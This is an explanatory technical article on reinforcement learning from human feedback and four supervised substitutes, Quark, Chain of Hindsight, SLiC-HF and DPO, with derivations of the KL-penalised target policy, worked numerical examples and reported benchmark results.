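# Supervised alternatives to reinforcement learning from human feedback: Quark, Chain of Hindsight, SLiC-HF and DPO compared

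## How does reinforcement learning from human feedback work, and why look for a substitute?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Developers first fit a second network, the reward model, to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. They then use reinforcement learning to make the language model produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The technique became widely known through ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022.

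The reinforcement learning part takes a lot of compute and is awkward to run. In 2022 and 2023, researchers published four methods that avoid most of it: Quark, Chain of Hindsight, SLiC-HF (sequence likelihood calibration with human feedback) and direct preference optimisation (DPO). Each builds information about answer quality into the loss (the quantity that training minimises) and then trains the model much as in ordinary fine-tuning.

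### Imitation and its ceiling

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a whole response is the product of these:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $y_t$ its $t$-th token, $y_{<t}$ the tokens before that one, and $\theta$ the model's parameters. If the tokens in a three-token response have probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the whole response has probability 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36. So for any prompt the model defines a probability distribution over all possible responses, and generating an answer means drawing from that distribution. In reinforcement learning, a rule that assigns probabilities to actions is called a policy. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal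 and colleagues, 2024) describes the language model as a policy, with the text so far as the situation and the next token as the action.

After pretraining on web text, a model only continues documents. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a model asked for the capital of France might reply with a list of similar questions about Germany and Italy. Developers usually address this first with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They collect prompts with good responses and adjust $\theta$ to make those responses more probable, token by token, which means minimising the average of $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ over the collection.

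At best, that loss produces a faithful copy of the people who wrote the responses, weak answers included. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) points out that its best solutions also minimise the KL divergence between the writers' distribution and the model's. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another, and is zero only when the two are identical. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) identifies two more problems. The loss doesn't distinguish between inventing a fact and picking the less likely of two synonyms, and at generation time the model continues from its own text, which can drift away from anything in the training data.

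Their experiments on summarising Reddit posts measured this. Labellers compared each model's summaries with summaries people had written, and preferred those of a large supervised model 43% of the time. A model that imitated people perfectly should score about 50%. A model with 1.3 billion parameters, a tenth of the size of the supervised one, reached 61% after training on human feedback. Part of the gain came from the feedback models writing longer summaries, but at 6.7 billion parameters length accounted for only about a third of the gap between feedback and supervised training.

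Supervised learning can teach quality, but it depends on the training data. According to *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025), a supervised loss does not directly optimise properties of a whole response, such as reliability or safety, unless the data represent those properties well enough. Supervised substitutes are therefore still possible, and all four compared here change what the data and the loss contain.

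### Three stages, two formulas

OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) is the standard example of the full procedure. Its first stage was supervised fine-tuning, which Lambert says used roughly 10,000 examples. A frozen copy of the resulting model usually serves later as the reference model, which the policy has to stay close to.

The second stage starts from comparisons. For each prompt a labeller sees two responses and picks the better, which yields a preference pair: one response marked chosen, $y_c$, and one marked rejected, $y_r$. People generally find it easier to judge two answers than to write an expert one, which is a large part of the appeal. To turn choices into scores, developers rely on the Bradley-Terry model, an assumption about how preferences arise. It holds that every response has a hidden reward and that the chance of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference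 between their rewards:

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_c) - r_\phi(x, y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The symbol $\succ$ means "is preferred to", $r_\phi(x,y)$ is the score that a reward model with parameters $\phi$ gives to response $y$, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% probability of being preferred. A response that leads by one point has a 73% probability, and one that leads by two points has 88%. Adding ten points to every response's score leaves these probabilities unchanged, so the scores have no natural zero.

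The reward model itself is normally the fine-tuned language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number in place of a next token. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RM}}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_c,\,y_r)\sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_c) - r_\phi(x, y_r)\big)\Big]$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of preference pairs and $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over it. A pair in which the chosen response leads by one point costs 0.31; if it trails by one point the cost is 1.31. This is plain supervised classification on a fixed dataset, and nothing in it calls for reinforcement learning.

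Reinforcement learning enters in the third stage, where the policy learns to produce responses that score well:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[r_\phi(x,y)] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_x}$ is the average over a set of prompts, $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}$ is the average over the policy's own responses to a prompt, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the KL divergence between the two models' distributions. For a single response, the penalty is $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's. With $\beta = 0.1$, a response that the policy is twice as likely to give as the reference model loses about 0.07 points of reward.

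The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, and a smaller value lets the policy move further from its starting point to gain reward. Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy's outputs close to the kind of text the reward model learned from, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a single style of answer.

### One step of PPO

The policy that maximises this objective is known to be the reference model reweighted by reward, but computing it exactly would require a sum over every possible response. Developers also can't run gradient descent through the whole pipeline. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) note in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the objective is not differentiable because text consists of discrete tokens. Gradients therefore can't pass from the score back through the sampled words to the parameters. The standard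 workaround in RLHF is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which samples responses and then makes the better ones more likely. A training step runs roughly as follows.

1. The policy receives a batch of prompts and generates a response to each.
2. The reward model gives each finished response one score. The reference model computes its own probabilities for the same tokens, and the training code subtracts the KL penalty. The score counts at the last token, while the penalty applies at every token along the way.
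3. A value network estimates, at each token, how much reward is still to come. The gap between the reward that actually followed and this estimate is the advantage, $A$. It is positive where things went better than expected, and so gives a separate signal for each token where the reward model supplied a single number for the whole response.
4. The optimiser raises the probability of tokens with positive advantage and lowers the probability of the others, within a limit. A further update moves the value network's estimates closer to the rewards that followed.

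The limit in the last step is PPO's best-known feature. Let $\rho$ be a token's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability when the policy generated it. PPO maximises the average over tokens of

$$\min\big(\rho A,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

where clip holds $\rho$ between the two bounds and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token with positive advantage that started at a probability of 0.10 gets no further push once it passes 0.12. The cut-off applies only to movement in the intended direction. If the same token has become less likely by accident, the gradient is still there to bring it back. Developers commonly take between one and four gradient steps on a batch, Lambert writes, before sampling again.

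Each of these steps uses the policy, the value network, the reward model and the reference model, so training systems usually hold all four in memory. The optimiser also stores running statistics for every parameter of the policy and the value network, because these two are being trained while the others stay frozen. Stiennon and colleagues used a policy, value network and reward model of equal size. They gave the value network its own parameters because early value updates damaged the policy when the two shared parameters. Four networks of 6.7 billion parameters each have about 27 billion in total, not counting the optimiser's statistics. Generating text inside the training loop also adds time.

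Rafailov and colleagues, who were introducing a competing method, call the whole procedure complex and often unstable. The complaint was common, though part of it applies specifically to PPO. Later reinforcement learning algorithms such as REINFORCE leave-one-out drop the value network and instead sample several responses to the same prompt, comparing each one's score with the average of the rest. They still have to generate and score responses throughout training. The four substitutes differ in how much of that work they remove.

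### Offline, online and on-policy

Training is offline if it uses a fixed set of responses, such as a published collection of preference pairs, and online if it samples new responses during training, as PPO does for every batch.

Responses are on-policy if the current policy generated them. PPO's first gradient step on a fresh batch uses on-policy responses. By the fourth step on that batch, the parameters have changed, so the responses come from a slightly older policy. PPO uses the ratio $\rho$ to correct for this.

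People use "on-policy" and "offline" inconsistently. Lambert notes that in work on preference training, people also call responses on-policy when they come from an earlier version of the same model, such as the fine-tuned checkpoint before any preference training. Stiennon and colleagues call their setting offline because they sent comparisons to labellers in large batches and retrained between batches, but they trained their policy with PPO, so it generated new summaries throughout training.

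### Two datasets that recur

Much of the evidence on these methods comes from two datasets. The first is TL;DR, named after the abbreviation for "too long; didn't read", which Reddit users put before a short summary of their own post. Stiennon and colleagues filtered about three million such posts down to 123,169, keeping only those with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens so that length would affect judgements of quality less. They then collected 64,832 human comparisons between pairs of summaries, so TL;DR provides both summaries to imitate and preference pairs. The preference labels are noisy, so no method that learns from them should be expected to predict them perfectly. On a subset of comparisons, labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time.

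The second dataset is Anthropic's helpful-harmless dialogue data from 2022, which has roughly 170,000 comparisons. Each example is a conversation between a person and an AI assistant that ends in two possible replies, with a label for the better one. In the helpfulness part, crowdworkers asked for assistance and chose the more useful reply. In the harmlessness part, they tried to provoke bad behaviour, and the label marks the less harmful reply. Unlike TL;DR, the dataset has no separately written reference answers, so researchers usually use the chosen replies as targets for supervised fine-tuning.

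### The four substitutes

Quark (2022) repeatedly samples responses from the policy, sorts them into bands by score, and fine-tunes the model to produce each response after a token for its band. At generation time, the model is given the top band's token. Chain of Hindsight (2023) fine-tunes on a fixed dataset of ranked responses, each labelled with written feedback such as "good" or "bad", and then prompts the model for a good response. SLiC-HF (2023) trains the policy until the log-probability of the chosen response exceeds that of the rejected one by a set margin, using pairs that are either existing or sampled once before training. DPO (2023) applies the reward-model loss to the policy, replacing the reward with $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio of policy to reference probability.

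Quark does not fit well under "offline" or "preference-based" training, the labels people often give all four methods. It samples responses during training, and it learns from a scalar score for each response, which can come from a model that was not trained on preference pairs, such as a toxicity classifier.

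## How can a supervised loss carry information about quality?

The best policy under the RLHF objective is the reference model reweighted by reward, and it has an explicit formula. A supervised method can train a model directly toward that policy if it has a way to approximate it from a finite set of responses.

### The policy that RLHF aims for

Take one prompt $x$ and allow the policy $\pi$ to be any distribution over responses. Define

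$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The normaliser $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. Put this in place of the reward in the KL-penalised objective and the reference model cancels:

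$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\Big[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\Big] = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*\big)$$

The first term does not depend on the policy, and the divergence is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the unique best policy. This result is older than RLHF for language models. Rafailov and colleagues derive it as the starting point for DPO, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) traces it to earlier work that treats control as probabilistic inference.

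A small example makes the formula concrete. Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses and $\beta = 1$.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference probability | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Reward | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Reference probability × exp(reward) | 1.48 | 1.36 | 0.30 |
| Target probability | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.10 |

The third row sums to $Z = 3.14$, and dividing each entry by $Z$ gives the target. Average reward rises from 0.9 under the reference model to 1.38 under the target. After subtracting the KL penalty, the target scores 1.14, while the reference model has no penalty and stays at 0.9. A policy that always answered A would earn a reward of 2 but incur a KL penalty of 1.61, so it would score 0.39, which is worse than not training at all.

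Lowering $\beta$ to 0.5 moves the target to 0.73, 0.25 and 0.02, and as $\beta$ approaches zero all the probability goes to A. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this "distribution collapse" and point out that it would happen even with a perfect reward function, because variety does not count towards the objective when only reward is maximised.

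With three responses, $Z$ is easy to compute. But a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about $10^{470}$ possible responses of 100 tokens each, and Rafailov and colleagues note that even estimating $Z$ takes a lot of computation. Some useful quantities don't depend on $Z$. One is the factor $e^{r/\beta}$ for a response that somebody has already sampled and scored. Another is the ratio between two responses' target probabilities, because $Z$ divides out. In the example, A should be $0.4 \times e \approx 1.09$ times as likely as B.

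There are three supervised routes towards the target: filter or weight the responses, condition on a label of their quality, or contrast a better response with a worse one. In each case the update to the policy is a weighted sum of log-probability gradients,

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mu}\big[\,w(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\big]$$

where $\mu$ is the distribution that the responses come from. The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the direction in parameter space that makes $y$ more probable. A positive weight $w$ moves the model that way and a negative weight moves it back. Ordinary fine-tuning gives every response a weight of 1. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) uses this form to compare supervised fine-tuning, DPO and PPO by their weights and the source of their responses, and *LaViDa-R1* (2026) extends the treatment to online versions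 of DPO and SLiC.

### Filtering and weighting

The most direct approach is to sample responses from the reference model, score them, and fine-tune on each with a nonnegative weight $w(x,y)$. Minimising $-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[w(x,y)\log\pi_\theta(y \mid x)]$ gives a policy proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ times $w$. If the weight is $e^{r/\beta}$, that policy is exactly $\pi^*$, and training doesn't require computing $Z$.

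Weighting responses this way requires many samples. With $\beta = 0.1$, a one-point lead in reward multiplies a response's weight by about 22,000, so one or two responses dominate a batch, and an excellent response that is never sampled contributes nothing.

Weighted fine-tuning also measures distance from the target differently from RLHF. It minimises $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*\|\pi_\theta)$, whereas RLHF minimises $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\|\pi^*)$. Both are zero when $\pi_\theta = \pi^*$. If the network can't represent the target exactly, the supervised version mostly penalises leaving out responses that the target includes, and the RLHF version mostly penalises producing responses that the target avoids.

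Reward-weighted regression, which some methods use, takes the reward itself as the weight. In the example, this gives probabilities of 0.44, 0.56 and 0. Adding one point to every reward changes them to 0.32, 0.53 and 0.16, although the target does not change. Since a Bradley-Terry reward model has no natural zero, anyone using its raw scores as weights has to choose a zero point, and that choice affects the policy.

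Filtering gives each response a weight of 0 or 1. A developer can keep every response above a threshold, or sample $n$ responses per prompt and keep the best. With the best of two samples, A is kept if either sample is A, which has probability $1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36$. C is kept only if both samples are C, which has probability $0.3^2 = 0.09$, and B has the remaining 0.55. Fine-tuning on the kept responses gives a policy with these probabilities, which scores 1.11 on the KL-penalised objective, not far below the target's 1.14. But best-of-two depends only on the ranking of the responses. If A's reward were 10 instead of 2, the target would put nearly all its probability on A, but the filtered policy would not change.

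STaR and ReST, two methods for training models on their own successful outputs, follow this pattern of sampling, filtering and fine-tuning. *Agent Q* (2024), a paper on training web agents, notes that such methods have no explicit KL penalty. Instead, the number of training rounds limits how far the policy moves. The missing penalty may matter less than it seems, since *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that an explicit penalty often changes little compared with stopping training at a chosen KL distance. *Agent Q* also reports that filtered fine-tuning tends to perform worse than reinforcement learning in text generation, particularly on reasoning.

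### Why filtering raises expected reward

Qin and Springenberg (2025) show in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning* that filtered fine-tuning maximises a lower bound on expected reward. Their argument adapts older work on reward-weighted regression, and Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025) repeat it line by line in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*.

Let the reward $R$ be 1 for a response that passes the filter and 0 otherwise, and suppose the responses come from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, which gives some probability to everything the policy might produce. The quantity of interest is the policy's average reward $J(\theta)$, with no KL penalty. Rewriting it as an average over the reference model's responses requires a correction for how much more or less likely the policy is to give each one:

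$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[R(x,y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\,R(x,y)\right]$$

For any positive number $u$, $u \ge 1 + \log u$, because the logarithm's curve never rises above its tangent at $u = 1$. Apply this to the ratio. Since $R$ is never negative, multiplying by it preserves the inequality:

$$J(\theta) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[R(x,y)\left(1+\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)\right] \;=\; c\;\mathbb{E}_{y\in\mathcal{D}^+}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] + \text{constant}$$

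Here $\mathcal{D}^+$ is the set of responses that passed and $c$ is the share of the reference model's responses that pass. The constant doesn't depend on $\theta$. The rest is the ordinary fine-tuning objective on the filtered data, which completes the proof. The same steps work for any nonnegative reward, with $R$ as the weight.

With the constant included, the bound equals $J$ when the policy is the reference model. Any policy that raises the bound above this value must therefore have a higher expected reward than the reference model, at least if the sample is large enough for the averages to be accurate.

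The bound is tight when the policy and the reference model give the passing responses similar probabilities, and it loosens as training moves the policy away from its starting point. If the policy is twice as likely as the reference model to give a response, the true ratio $u$ is 2 and $1 + \log u$ is 1.69. If it is a tenth as likely, $u$ is 0.1 and $1 + \log u$ is −1.30.

Qin and Springenberg illustrate the drawback with a choice between two levers. The left lever gives a reward of 1 half the time, and the right one always does. The reference policy picks each equally often, so a dataset of successes contains twice as many right pulls as left. Fine-tuning on it produces a policy that pulls left a third of the time and averages a reward of 5/6, compared with 3/4 for the reference policy and 1 for always pulling right. Training doesn't reach the best policy because that policy gives zero probability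 to the successful left pulls in the dataset, and the logarithm of zero makes the bound minus infinity.

Repeating the sampling and filtering with each new policy would help. The odds of left against right halve with each round, so the share of left pulls falls from a third to a fifth and then a ninth. Each new sample makes the current policy the reference, and at that reference the bound is tight and its gradient matches that of expected reward. *Beyond Log Likelihood* (2025) cites a related result by Davis and Recht, who found that with right-or-wrong rewards, several popular reinforcement learning algorithms optimize an increasing function of the probability of a correct answer.

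Reweighting fixed data can also tighten the bound. Qin and Springenberg give more weight to passing responses to which a recent copy of the policy assigns a higher probability than the reference model does, and they clip the weights to prevent extreme values. In the lever example, this recovers the best policy from successes alone. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 worked solutions and reached 66.7% on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, compared with 56.7% for plain fine-tuning on the same data. That is a difference of three problems out of 30. On MATH500, a larger set, the difference was 0.4 percentage points.

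Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) derive a similar change in a different way in *On the Generalization of SFT*. They rewrite the ordinary fine-tuning gradient as a reinforcement learning gradient in which the reward is 1 for reproducing the training response exactly. Each response is also weighted by $1/\pi_\theta$, so a response with probability 0.01 has a weight of 100. They attribute unstable updates to this weight and cancel it by multiplying each token's loss by the token's current probability. Across five mathematics benchmarks, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 15.9% before training, 18.0% after ordinary fine-tuning and 31.6% after fine-tuning with the change.

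The gain doesn't carry over to every subject. When Zhu and colleagues trained LLaMA-2-7B on 10,000 medical questions, the reweighted loss lowered average accuracy from 31.4% to 29.2%, while ordinary fine-tuning raised it to 33.4%. The policy had drifted far from the original model, concentrating on examples to which it already assigned high probability. Adding a KL penalty to the reweighted loss raised accuracy to 42.0%, so a loss whose weights depend on the policy may need the same KL penalty as RLHF.

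### Conditioning on a label

Conditional training keeps every response and adds a label of its quality, $\ell$, to the input. The update is

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y,\ell)}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y \mid x, \ell)\big]$$

and every weight is 1. A bad response gets as strong a push as a good one, but the push makes it more likely after the label "bad". At generation time the user supplies the label "good". Quark and Chain of Hindsight both take this route.

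Bayes' rule gives the distribution that a perfectly trained model would then produce. If the training responses come from the reference model,

$$p(y \mid x, \text{good}) = \frac{p(\text{good} \mid x, y)\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}{p(\text{good} \mid x)}$$

This has the same form as $\pi^*$, with $p(\text{good} \mid x)$ as the normaliser. The two are equal when the probability that a response is labelled "good" is proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$, with the same constant for every response to a given prompt. The network learns a distribution for each label whose probabilities already sum to one, so it never computes the denominator explicitly.

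Korbak and colleagues obtain the equality by definition. They set $\beta = 1$ and let $e^{r}$ be the probability that a response is good, which requires rewards of zero or less, since a probability can't exceed 1. Subtracting 2 from each reward in the example makes them all zero or less without changing the target. A is then labeled good 100% of the time, B 37% and C 14%. About 42% of the reference model's responses are good overall, and dividing each response's contribution by this total gives 0.47, 0.43 and 0.10 again.

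On this reading, $\beta$ describes how strong the evidence is. In the terms of *Conditioning Predictive Models*, a strong penalty corresponds to a modest update of the original model, and a very weak one corresponds to treating the evidence as certain. Conditional training has no $\beta$ to adjust, so how far the policy moves depends on how the labels were made. For example, requiring a "good" label from two independent raters, each following the exponential rule, would square the probability of that label, which has the same effect as halving $\beta$.

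Real labels need not follow an exponential rule. If a rater always calls A and B good and C bad, conditioning on "good" gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.29, 0.71 and 0. Filtering out C and fine-tuning on the rest would give the same result, so for an ideal model the two methods are equivalent whenever they use the same label. In practice, they differ because conditional training also uses the bad responses, which may teach the network something about what separates them from the good ones.

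By Bayes' rule, the result also depends on the source of the data. If people or other models wrote the responses, their distribution replaces $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ in the formula. Asking for "good" then yields responses like the better ones those sources wrote.

### Contrasting two responses

A contrastive loss takes a preference pair and falls as the chosen response becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. Its update has the form

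$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_c,\,y_r)}\Big[k\,\nabla_\theta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}\Big], \qquad k \ge 0$$

The logarithm of the ratio is the difference between the two log-probabilities, so the chosen response has weight $k$ and the rejected one has weight $-k$. In SLiC-HF's margin loss, $k$ is constant until the gap between the two log-probabilities is wide enough and zero after that. In DPO it shrinks gradually as the policy ranks the pair correctly by a wider margin. Filtering, weighting by a non-negative reward, and conditioning never produce a negative weight. PPO does, whenever a token's advantage is negative.

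Bad responses still become less likely under filtering, because probabilities must sum to one, but the reduction isn't specific to them. Suppose the model has one adjustable score for each of A, B and C and converts the scores to probabilities with a softmax, as language models do for tokens. Starting from the reference probabilities, a step that raises $\log \pi_\theta(\mathrm{A})$ changes the three scores in the proportions +0.8, −0.5 and −0.3. B's score falls more than C's, even though B is the better response, because B started with a higher probability. A step that contrasts A with C changes the scores in the proportions +1, 0 and −1. In a real network the responses share parameters, so the effects on other responses are harder to predict.

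Pairs also offer a way round the normaliser. The target requires that

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_c \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_r \mid x)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)} + \frac{r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)}{\beta}$$

and $Z$ does not appear. In the example, a policy with the right ratio of A to B and of B to C has all three probabilities right. DPO builds its loss on this cancellation. SLiC-HF asks for a fixed margin whatever the difference in reward, so it generally ends up at a different policy.

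Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025), in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, tested how much negative examples help. They used Llama 3 8B to write 16 solutions to each training question in GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and gave correct solutions a reward of 1 and the others −1. Their method trains on both kinds and reduces the weight of a wrong solution as the policy becomes less likely to produce it. Fine-tuning on the correct solutions alone was stable but ended with substantially lower accuracy than this method. Using the rewards directly as weights on the fixed dataset worked at first, but training then collapsed, and most of the output was degenerate by the end.

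The collapse occurs because a response's log-probability can fall without limit. With a constant negative weight, the objective keeps improving as the response's probability approaches zero. The lower-bound proof also fails, because multiplying $u \ge 1 + \log u$ by a negative reward reverses the inequality. Training then maximises an upper bound, which can rise while expected reward falls. SLiC-HF and DPO limit this effect through $k$, which reaches or approaches zero once the policy separates the pair clearly enough.

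## How does Quark train on reward levels?

Quark (Quantized Reward Konditioning) repeats conditional training in rounds, and after each round the model generates new responses to train on in the next. In *Quark*, Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022) used the method to make GPT-2 less toxic and less repetitive, and to shift the sentiment of its text.

### The training loop

Quark needs a pretrained language model, a set of prompts and a function that gives each response a score. Training runs as follows.

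1. The original model responds to every prompt. Each prompt, response and score goes into a pool.
2. The program sorts the pool by score and cuts it into $K$ equal parts, or quantiles. Each quantile has its own reward token, from $r_1$ for the lowest scores to $r_K$ for the highest. These tokens are new entries in the model's vocabulary.
3. The model trains on responses from all $K$ quantiles, with the matching reward token in front of the prompt.
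4. The current model responds to the prompts again, this time with $r_K$ in front of each one. The new responses and their scores join the pool, and the loop returns to step 2.

After training, every prompt includes $r_K$, the token for the highest reward quantile. The toxicity experiments used five quantiles ($K = 5$) and 8,000 gradient steps, with 16 rounds of sampling, about one every 500 steps. Old responses stay in the pool, but a response that started in the top fifth is relabeled with a lower quantile once enough better ones arrive.

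Lu and colleagues call Quark an online, off-policy reinforcement learning algorithm. It is online because the current model keeps supplying responses, and off-policy because training also uses responses from earlier versions of the model. The update itself is supervised. In the notation used so far, Quark maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{k}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}^k}\Big[\log\pi_\theta(y \mid x, r_k) \;-\; \beta\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, r_k, y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

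where $\mathcal{D}^k$ is the $k$-th quantile, the average over $k$ gives all quantiles equal weight, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the original model. The first term is ordinary fine-tuning with a reward token in the input. The second keeps the policy near the original model at each token, whichever reward token is in front. The scores affect training only through the sort, so there is no value network and no gradient through the scoring function.

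### What K does

The three responses from before, A, B and C, have reference probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 and rewards of 2, 1 and 0. In the first pool, C fills the bottom 30%, B the next 50% and A the top 20%. We ignore the KL term for now and assume that the model fits its data perfectly. With $K = 5$, the top fifth contains only A, so a prompt with $r_5$ always yields A. With $K = 2$, the top half contains all of A and part of B, so a prompt with $r_2$ yields A with probability 0.4 and B with probability 0.6.

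A larger $K$ therefore selects more strongly for high-reward answers. With $\beta = 1$, the $K = 2$ policy scores 1.01 on the RLHF objective, compared with 0.39 for always answering A. As with best-of-two filtering, the policy depends only on the order of the reward scores.

Repeated rounds make the selection stricter, and without a penalty even the least selective setting, $K = 2$, ends at a single response. Suppose each round adds as many responses as the first pool held. The first new responses are 40% A and 60% B, which raises A's share of the pool to 30% and its share of the top half to 60%. A's share of the top half then rises to 80% after the next round and 100% after one more.

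### A penalty in the opposite direction

Quark penalises the KL divergence from the original model to the policy, often called forward KL, whereas RLHF penalises the divergence from the policy to the original model. As in weighted fine-tuning, forward KL mainly penalises omissions, here the policy giving too little probability to text that the original model would write. The penalty grows without limit as the policy's probability for a token in that text approaches zero.

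The effect on Quark has a simple form. Let $q_k$ be the distribution of the next token in quantile $k$, given the text so far. The policy that maximises the objective is then

$$\pi_\theta = \frac{q_k + \beta\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}{1+\beta}$$

which is a blend of the quantile and the original model. Lu and colleagues used $\beta = 0.05$ for toxicity, which gives the original model a weight of just under 5%. If each response in the example is a single token, the $K = 5$ policy changes from always answering A to probabilities of 0.962, 0.024 and 0.014. So $\beta$ in Quark is a mixing weight, whereas in RLHF it sets how much reward a given departure from the reference model must earn. For longer responses the blend applies at each token, and a whole response can still become very unlikely.

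The direction of the KL divergence also matters when the objective contains the reward itself. According to *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026), a reward objective with a forward KL penalty gives each response the probability $\beta\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/(\lambda - r)$, where $\lambda$ makes the probabilities sum to one. With $\beta = 0.1$, response C keeps a probability of 0.015, compared with about three in a billion under the RLHF penalty. However, the same paper proves that forward KL does not guarantee variety, since a large enough gap in reward, relative to $\beta$, still puts nearly all the probability on the best response.

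Experiments comparing the two directions of KL divergence have had mixed results, and they used reward-maximising training on newer models rather than Quark. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) reports that a model trained with forward KL kept several styles of solution, while one trained with reverse KL, the usual direction, kept only one. However, *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) found that reverse KL worked better on mathematics problems with Qwen3-1.7B-Base, which suggests that forward KL kept the outputs more varied than the task needed. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) used a penalty to keep the model close to the one that generated the samples, and found that forward KL made training steadier but lowered final performance.

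### Control codes and the Decision Transformer

Putting a label in front of the text predates Quark. *CTRL* (Keskar, McCann and colleagues, 2019) trained a 1.63-billion-parameter model on 140 GB of text in which every sequence began with a control code, such as "Wikipedia", "Horror" or "Reviews". Some codes amounted to quality labels. After "Reviews Rating: 5.0" the model praised a hair product, and after "Reviews Rating: 1.0" it complained about a flimsy phone case. But the codes came from structure already in the data, and the training was not designed to improve on that data.

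*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) applied the same idea to games and simulated robots. Its model trains on recorded episodes in which each action follows a return-to-go, the total reward from that moment to the end of the episode. At test time the user supplies a target return, and the program subtracts each reward from the target as the model earns it. Trained only on random walks through a graph, the model found shortest paths when asked for the highest return. Using 1% of a recorded Atari dataset, it was competitive with conservative Q-learning, a leading offline method, on three of four games. On the fourth, Qbert, it scored 15 against 104 for conservative Q-learning.

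Chen and colleagues also tested whether their model, the Decision Transformer, was just imitating the best episodes. On robot tasks with plenty of data, imitating only the top 10% to 40% of the data often did about as well. In one walking task, imitating the top quarter scored 80.9, compared with 74.0 for the Decision Transformer. This fits the Bayes' rule account of conditioning, under which an ideal model behaves the same whether it is conditioned on a label or trained only on examples with that label.

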